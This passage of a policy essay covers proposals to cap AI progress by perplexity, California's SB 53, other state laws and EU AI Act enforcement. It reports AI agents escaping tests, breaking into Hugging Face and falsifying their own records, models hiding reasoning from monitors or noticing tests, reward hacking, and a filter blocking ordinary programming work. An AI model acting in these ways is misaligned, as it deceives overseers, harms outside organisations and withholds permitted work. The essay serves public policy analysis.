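| A later model | 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
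| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that perplexity has remained a useful measure while ordinary tests have become too easy. New abilities appeared as perplexity fell, including some that nobody had thought to test for. He expects more surprises as it falls further and thinks AI could produce a burst of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027. He doubts that monitoring would improve fast enough to keep up. A limit on perplexity could therefore stop development before an unknown ability appears, whereas a limit on hacking scores works only for hacking.

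He also admits four weaknesses. Companies use different test texts, perplexity does not correspond to any useful task, it does not reflect improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. Near that minimum, a tiny drop in perplexity might mean a large gain in ability.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's openness but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar perplexity scores. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

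Comparing scores between companies is a practical problem that they can probably solve. If a model splits text into smaller pieces, called tokens, each one is usually easier to predict, which lowers the model's score. Microsoft avoided the problem by splitting text the same way as OpenAI and, with permission, using OpenAI's test data. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. For other companies, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested measuring predictions per byte of text instead of per token. The companies would also need a shared set of test texts that none of them had trained on.

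The main decisions have not been made. Altman and Brockman set no number or deadline, named no referee and gave the government no role, as Infobae notes. Pachocki suggested that one safety milestone could be a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. But according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he did not specify how anyone would measure a milestone or who would verify it. Until those details are settled, a company can support the idea without accepting any limit.

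### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called the proposal valuable and published Anthropic's loss figures in return, but argued that pretraining loss has three drawbacks as a limit.

He first objects that it ignores gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

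| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Loss also failed to track capability in Anthropic's own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

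Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a developer could stay under it by adjusting its training so that the loss looked worse, without making the finished model any weaker.

He also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended task. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Its newer models with stronger pretraining also scored better on automated tests for misalignment, where lower scores are better, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan cautions that models are increasingly aware of being tested, which makes those scores harder to trust.

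Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit would also leave companies free to look for better training methods while they wait. They could then improve their models quickly once the limit rose.

These objections are strong against using perplexity as the only measure, but OpenAI did not propose that. A rule could require safeguards when a model's loss falls below 0.89 or its capability score exceeds 145, for example. GPT-4.5 would meet the first condition and o3 the second. Combining measures also makes the rule harder to game, since a developer that disguised its model's loss would still have to hide what the finished model can do.

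Another reason to limit pretraining separately, which Kaplan partly concedes, is that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor can read it. Kaplan thinks developers can compensate by making their monitoring models stronger too. He also suggests testing directly whether models can evade monitors, tracking how much AI speeds up research, placing outside auditors inside companies and delaying internal use of new models. These measures address the danger more directly than a perplexity limit does, but they need more access and judgement. Outsiders can check perplexity quickly, which is useful when companies don't trust one another.

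### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google supported him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the four men's companies, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of products the subscribers had paid for.

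Companies that publicly support the same idea have not necessarily made an agreement under antitrust law, and a company that slows down by its own decision is in a safer legal position than one that does so in return for a rival's promise. But an exchange of promises is what would solve the problem in the payoff table. Good intentions may not protect companies that make such an exchange. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price.

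Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, but Altman said safety work need not wait for one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

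One good reason to keep any waiver narrow is that a slowdown could help the companies financially, because each new generation of models costs more to build. Infobae cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled at about $50 billion a year, while four of its computing contracts commit it to about $710 billion over several years. OpenAI did not confirm the revenue figure. A waiver that let companies share test results, attack methods and incident reports would pose little risk to customers. One that let them agree on training schedules or release dates would need a public authority to approve the terms and watch for abuse.

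Companies would not need a private agreement if a law set the limit. Amodei prefers a law because it would also bind companies that did not volunteer. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News.

### What voluntary accords add

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework.

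The accord probably deserves some credit for that. Only a few companies had a framework before Seoul, and a public deadline made it embarrassing to have none. Lawmakers also built on the frameworks, which California and the European Union now require. But eight signatories had published nothing after a year and a half, and the accord contained no penalty for them. It also let each company choose its own thresholds, which helps explain why the documents differ so much in quality.

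Altman has linked the perplexity proposal to a later agreement, the White House Accords, under which developers agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. The Accords could be a useful forum for choosing common test texts and a way of reporting results. This work mainly requires coordination, and a company gives up little by taking part. A promise to stop at a particular score is different, because a company that breaks it gains most when the others keep it.

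## California's choice to require disclosure before stricter rules

The companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks faced no penalty if they didn't. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The state had nearly adopted a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to disclose what they are doing.

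### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 computing operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general. The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom against the bill, calling the concerns behind it hypothetical.

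| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Sent to the attorney general | Published by the developer |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Companies that supply computing power | Covered | Not covered |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | The existing Office of Emergency Services |
| Legal exposure | Liability for harm or imminent threats | Up to $1 million for each broken duty |

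Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. It would have applied strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions, regardless of where people used it. He also thought the state should first study how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

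The objection about size also applies to SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. A crude threshold does less harm in a law that requires little of the companies above it, but it still misses the same small models. The objection about use is stronger for a chatbot that gives medical advice than for a model that can write exploits, because the second is dangerous whoever the customer is. The 2026 break-ins all happened in tests, with no customer involved.

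Newsom's point about evidence has held up better, because the shift towards more computing after training came within months of the veto and weakened thresholds based on training compute. He still agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act without Congress. He asked the academics and policy experts Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li to lead a study of what the state should do.

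### Why early choices last

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, took no position on any bill. Its main historical argument is that, because of path dependence, governments often have only a short period in which they can easily shape a technology.

Its first example is the internet. Engineers designed the early protocols for a small community of users who trusted one another. Researchers had already documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines online. It spread beyond his control and compromised 5–10% of those machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained as the network grew into a commercial system. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that security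 failures now cost consumers between 0.9% and 4.1% of GDP a year, though they don't estimate how much of that a safer early design would have prevented.

In the tobacco and energy cases, companies knew more than they admitted. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. When the government required a warning on packets in 1966, the companies successfully lobbied to limit it to a single line. Weak federal rules then overrode stronger efforts by the states. In energy, a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute predicted that carbon dioxide levels could rise 25% by 2000. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

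The report also gives three shorter examples of rules that helped. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. In 1984, 65% of Americans in a poll still opposed laws requiring people to wear them, yet belts have since saved an estimated 8,900 lives a year. California's building codes specify details as small as the height of a stair, but builders still put up houses every day. Pesticide regulators test for toxicity, revise their decisions as the science changes and allow exemptions in emergencies. They fine farmers who break the rules and help them switch to safer methods.

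### How well the comparisons fit AI

Bommasani and colleagues point out several differences between AI and their examples. They don't claim that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives. A state can enforce a building code within its borders, but software crosses them. A seat belt mainly protects the person who wears it, whereas nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society.

The internet comparison fits some AI decisions much better than others. The early protocols lasted because every new machine had to work with the old ones. Developers replace their models every few months and can train the next one differently, as OpenAI did when it began penalising flattery in GPT-5. Open weights are closer to the internet case, and so are AI systems that hospitals or power companies build into their equipment. The comparison therefore supports early rules for decisions that are hard to reverse,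 and gives less reason to write today's testing methods into law.

The tobacco and energy cases support outside checks on what companies tell the public. The nearest parallel in AI is that Anthropic was less candid in its public August 2026 risk report than it was in private. But AI developers have also published some of the worst evidence against themselves, including Anthropic's finding that its models were misaligned. A state can want independent checks without assuming that companies are running a campaign of deception.

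Seat belts are a good argument for cheap precautions that don't make a product less useful. Publishing a framework and reporting an accident are such precautions. An outside audit is too, so the example doesn't favour SB 53 over SB 1047. It is a weaker argument for safeguards such as the filter on Claude Fable 5, which blocked ordinary programming requests. The pesticide example involves a stricter rule than either bill, because a company must register a pesticide before selling it.

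The report's choice of cases is a more general weakness. In all six, earlier action would have helped or the rules worked well. The report includes no detailed case of an early rule that proved useless or kept a valuable product off the market. The cases show that early choices can matter for decades, but we can't use them to estimate how often acting early is a mistake.

### Paying for evidence before deciding

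Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". Developers know most about their models, so the state lets them design their own precautions, but it requires them to publish those precautions and has someone check the claims. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 in similar terms, as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. In effect, the state accepts a small burden now to get information that it hopes will help it make a better decision about strict rules later.

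Whether this is worthwhile depends on a few probabilities and costs, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that frontier models are dangerous enough to cause a disaster costing 100, and that strict rules would prevent it. Those rules cost 15 if the state adopts them now and 10 if it adopts them in two years, because they would be in force for less time. A disclosure law costs 1. If the models are dangerous, there is an 80% chance that the disclosures lead the state to adopt strict rules in time. If the models are harmless, there is a 10% chance that a false alarm leads the state to adopt the rules anyway.

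Strict rules now cost 15 in every case. Waiting costs 20 on average, which is 20% of 100. The expected cost of disclosure has three parts:

- 1 for the disclosure law.
- 0.8 for false alarms, because there is an 80% chance that the models are harmless, and then a 10% chance of paying 10 for unnecessary rules.
- 5.6 for the dangerous case. The state pays 10 for strict rules 80% of the time and suffers the disaster the other 20%, for an average of 28, and there is a 20% chance of being in this case.

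The total is 7.4, about half the cost of strict rules now. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Expected cost | Disaster can't come before the later decision | If models are dangerous, 75% chance that disaster comes first | Disclosure reveals the danger only 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Wait | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Disclosure, then decide | 7.4 | 18.2 | 16.4 |

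Disclosure becomes worse than strict rules once the chance that the disaster comes first exceeds about 53%, because information is of little use after the harm it was meant to prevent. Even with no risk of early disaster, disclosure needs at least a 38% chance of exposing the danger and getting the legislature to act, so a badly designed law that reveals too little could still be the worse choice.

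The example assumes that strict rules work, which Newsom doubted. If rules written now would prevent only half of the damage, the average loss from adopting them is 25, more than from waiting. People could therefore agree on how dangerous AI was but disagree about SB 1047 because they disagreed about whether anyone yet knew enough to write good rules.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Performing that many would take nearly four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so developers can't stay under the threshold by shifting computing to those stages. It excludes the computing that a finished model uses to answer questions.

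A developer of such a model is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier draft set the threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down models they controlled, while that earlier draft only required them to disclose whether they could. The final law dropped the disclosure requirement.

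Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, when releasing it. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

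Large developers' most important duty is to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how developers define dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of using models internally. Developers also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use, usually every three months. This gives officials some information about models that the public hasn't seen.

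The law lets each company decide what its framework says. A company that breaks its own rules can face a penalty, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable. But that also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, as Stelling and colleagues had already found many of them to be. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic's decision in early 2026 to drop its promise to pause.

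A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller company has to report incidents but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't.

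SB 53 also protects employees who warn officials or their managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must let employees report concerns internally and anonymously, and must update the person who made the report each month. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

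These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on another team may be the first to see something alarming, but would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. This leaves a gap, since much of the behaviour that worries safety researchers is legal.

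### Why the break-ins did not count as incidents

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, one from unauthorised access to a model's weights and the other from loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they stole data and disrupted a company, but there is no sign that they injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage.

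The fourth kind fits the episode more closely. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its staff. OpenAI therefore arguably had to report the episode, if it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

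State officials disagreed. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The outside investigators published their findings about the falsified records later that month, so he may not have known about them. But his office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

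The cases at Anthropic and Meta fell outside the law too. Their models had entered other organisations' systems, whereas the fourth category concerns deception of the developer. In the British government's tests, an agent deceived an outside software maintainer rather than its developer. There is no public evidence that any developer reported these break-ins under SB 53, but such reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will not publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027 at the earliest.

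The gap was partly deliberate. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments made before the final vote limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. This reduces trivial reports, but it also leaves out near misses, from which aviation learned so much.

A wider definition alone would have changed little in July. OpenAI and Anthropic both went public within a week of discovering their first cases, well within the 15-day deadline. That deadline runs from discovery, and the longest delays came earlier, when nobody was looking for such cases. A report to the state could still have mattered in other cases. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that developers disclosed several breakouts weeks or months late, some only after independent researchers had found them.

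OpenAI's proposal addresses both problems. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged inside the company in May, which were the earliest warning. Constantin describes OpenAI as a former opponent of SB 53, but *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (Diario TI, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom asked for harmonised rules without naming the bill.

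### Whether SB 1047 would have done better

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an interest in that conclusion, though others share it. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, don't regret doing so, and Khanna prefers federal regulation.

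The shutdown requirement would probably have made no difference, because OpenAI could already stop its tests and its on-call staff decided not to when the first alert arrived. An annual audit would have been more likely to help. An auditor might have asked who had to stop a run when a supposedly isolated agent reached the internet, and found that OpenAI had no rule for this. But an auditor who checked the paperwork and missed the faulty network would have given OpenAI false reassurance.

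SB 1047 would also have given the attorney general a law written for this kind of harm. Without one, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under older, general laws. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he claims that OpenAI violated the state's unfair competition law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other people's systems. He also claims that unsafe testing is a public nuisance because the possible harm outweighs its social value.

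According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts incidents the company reported itself, not confirmed attacks. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major developer has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

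The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI organisations named as defendants would owe $400,000 in total, but the court could count violations differently. The orders Bonta seeks matter more, since they could change how OpenAI tests its models and make it give up profits.

The suit supports one of the California Report's lessons from the Morris case, that courts apply general laws when no specific one exists. Courts can fill such a gap, but they act late and one defendant at a time. Bonta's office also complained that OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A disclosure law should have made at least some of those questions unnecessary.

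### The first year

The fullest assessment so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report that Scott Singer and 12 co-authors wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November. They see SB 53 as a critical first step towards better evidence. They also want California to build up its capacity to test models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Anthropic's declaration about faster research in the same month made that preparation more urgent.

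Singer and Cuéllar worked on both this assessment and the California Report, so they are judging their own idea. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, one of the advisers has moved to OpenAI, and another co-author has joined the state office that receives the incident reports. The assessment's criticisms are more persuasive because these people had little incentive to find fault.

The "trust" half of the policy was in place by 2026, but the "verify" half was still weak. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York had a clear way to check whether developers follow their own frameworks. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state's access to quarterly internal risk summaries might help, but Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns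 that they could become a formality unless officials analyse them.

Most of the important public evidence in 2026 did not come from California's disclosure requirements. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI chose to explain it and to invite METR to investigate. The law may have encouraged some of this openness, because it bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but nobody has shown that it did. The disclosure rules added only what California learned beyond what companies would have disclosed anyway, and the public can't yet see how much that was.

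The policy has imposed little burden, though, and no catastrophe has occurred before the state could reconsider it. By that measure, starting with disclosure has not failed. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But the break-ins were the sort of warning that disclosure was meant to provide, and the state's reporting rule didn't cover them. The state could easily fix this by requiring reports of any unauthorised entry into an outsider's systems. That requirement would have covered the attack on Hugging Face without bringing back the rest of SB 1047.

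Under SB 53, the state's technology department must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The legislature has to pass any change. The department isn't required to review the definition of a critical safety incident, so lawmakers will have to revisit that one themselves.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in 2025, and the state later amended it to resemble SB 53 more closely. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, less than a week before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the law was not a response to the break-ins.

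| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

The New York dates and deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois also has a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Developers must send their incident reports to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general.

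A 72-hour deadline would help officials respond to an ongoing attack. It can also produce incomplete or mistaken reports. Anthropic, for example, needed six weeks to work out that its first explanation of the break-ins was wrong. A short deadline works best when developers can amend a report after filing it, as SB 53 allows.

The larger change is in Illinois, where an independent auditor will check each year whether a large developer is following its framework. This provides some of the verification that California lacks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists further rules on what auditors may see and what companies must publish about the results. The audit can show that a company isn't following its framework, but a company with a weak framework could still pass.

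All three states' laws may also have the gap found in California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the other two. If that includes the definition of an incident, a repeat of the July break-in might not be reportable in Illinois either. Each state that copies the definition makes it harder for the next to choose a better one, so the law itself becomes path dependent.

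### The objections from industry

When Newsom signed SB 53, the lobbying group Chamber of Progress warned that it could discourage startups, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz thought it could strengthen the largest companies. *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs, 2025) also reports that Anthropic supported the bill and Meta called it a constructive step.

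The worry about startups is hard to justify under SB 53 as it stands. The law applies only to companies that train a model with an enormous and expensive amount of computing power, and its heavier duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's large model doesn't become a frontier developer unless it uses that much computing power itself. The objection would be stronger if the state lowered the computing threshold to cover small but dangerous models, as Newsom's criticism of SB 1047 implies it should.

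Conflicting state rules are a more serious concern. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork, and Senator Ted Cruz has called the prospect "cataclysmic". Each new state law adds another agency, form and deadline. But the three laws are similar enough that a developer could write one framework, report within 72 hours everywhere and reuse its Illinois audit. MultiState (2025) predicted that aligning New York's law with California's would help answer complaints about a patchwork. Congress would have a much better reason to step in if obeying one state's law meant breaking another's.

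Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict. OpenAI wants compatible state laws to become the basis for a national standard. Cruz would block state rules even though the country has no comprehensive federal AI law. That risks repeating what happened with tobacco, when a weak national rule displaced stronger ones.

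In September, the legislators who wrote the three state laws, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked developers to negotiate a pace for AI development that outsiders could verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their explanation that AI will probably advance faster than governments can act. The first audit duties in Illinois begin almost 18 months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

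## The EU's broad early AI law and the postponement of part of it

California's law covers a few large developers and mostly requires them to provide information. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers uses of AI from chatbots to exam marking and bans certain uses. In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk uses six days before they were due to start. It kept the rules for the most capable models on schedule.

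### Sorting AI by use

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, when most AI products did one job. The proposal therefore sorted AI mainly by its use. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Systems that manipulate or exploit people | Bans them |
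| High risk | Ranking CVs, marking exams, assessing loan applications | Sets duties on data quality, documentation, human oversight and reliability |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Requires companies to tell people that AI is involved |
| Minimal or no risk | Spam filters | Adds no significant duties |

High-risk uses come in two groups: standalone systems in eight listed areas, such as employment and education, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

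ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the EU's lawmakers were still negotiating. Its underlying model could do tasks as different as ranking CVs and writing poems, so a law based on intended use had no obvious category for it. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on such models, partly to protect young European AI companies. The final deal that December included binding duties but left much of the detail to a code.

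All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. These include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### The compute threshold and the Code of Practice

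Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this top group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. California's threshold is ten times as high. The Commission can also add a smaller model if it has many users or access to powerful tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The law firm Pinsent Masons says developers have two weeks to notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold, and can argue that their model is an exception.

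The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to keep a safety framework, assess a model's risks before release and report serious incidents. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

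The Code probably changed what developers write more than what they do. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the number of companies with safety frameworks had more than doubled that year, but the Seoul commitments and California's law also pushed companies to adopt them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after signing the Code. OpenAI had also signed it before its staff restarted the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

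The Code's incident rules may prove more useful. They give signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, a category that fits the Hugging Face attack better than California's definition does. The reports go to the Commission, not the public, so outsiders can't easily tell how well the rules work.

### The first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office spent that year helping companies comply. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set covered security, outside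 testing and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data or joined informal talks.

The Commission then sought information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments. Both replied on 24 November.

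In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

The EU law could eventually bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could not reach copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

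Any case will probably depend on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market. Constantin cites lawyers who think the exemption covers the break-ins, since they all happened in tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which the American government had cleared for a broad launch three days before the attack on Hugging Face. If the exemption covered every test of a model already on sale, a developer could avoid responsibility for a dangerous experiment by running it as research. OpenAI could also object that the attack came three weeks before the Commission could impose fines.

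The Commission has been able to ask for details without first showing that the break-ins met a legal definition of an incident, a requirement that was the obstacle in California. It also plans to rely less on companies' answers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test advanced models itself.

Using these powers may have serious political consequences. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law in July, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. If the Commission delays because the law is unclear, it should say so, or companies will reasonably suspect that it fears American retaliation.

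### Why the high-risk rules slipped

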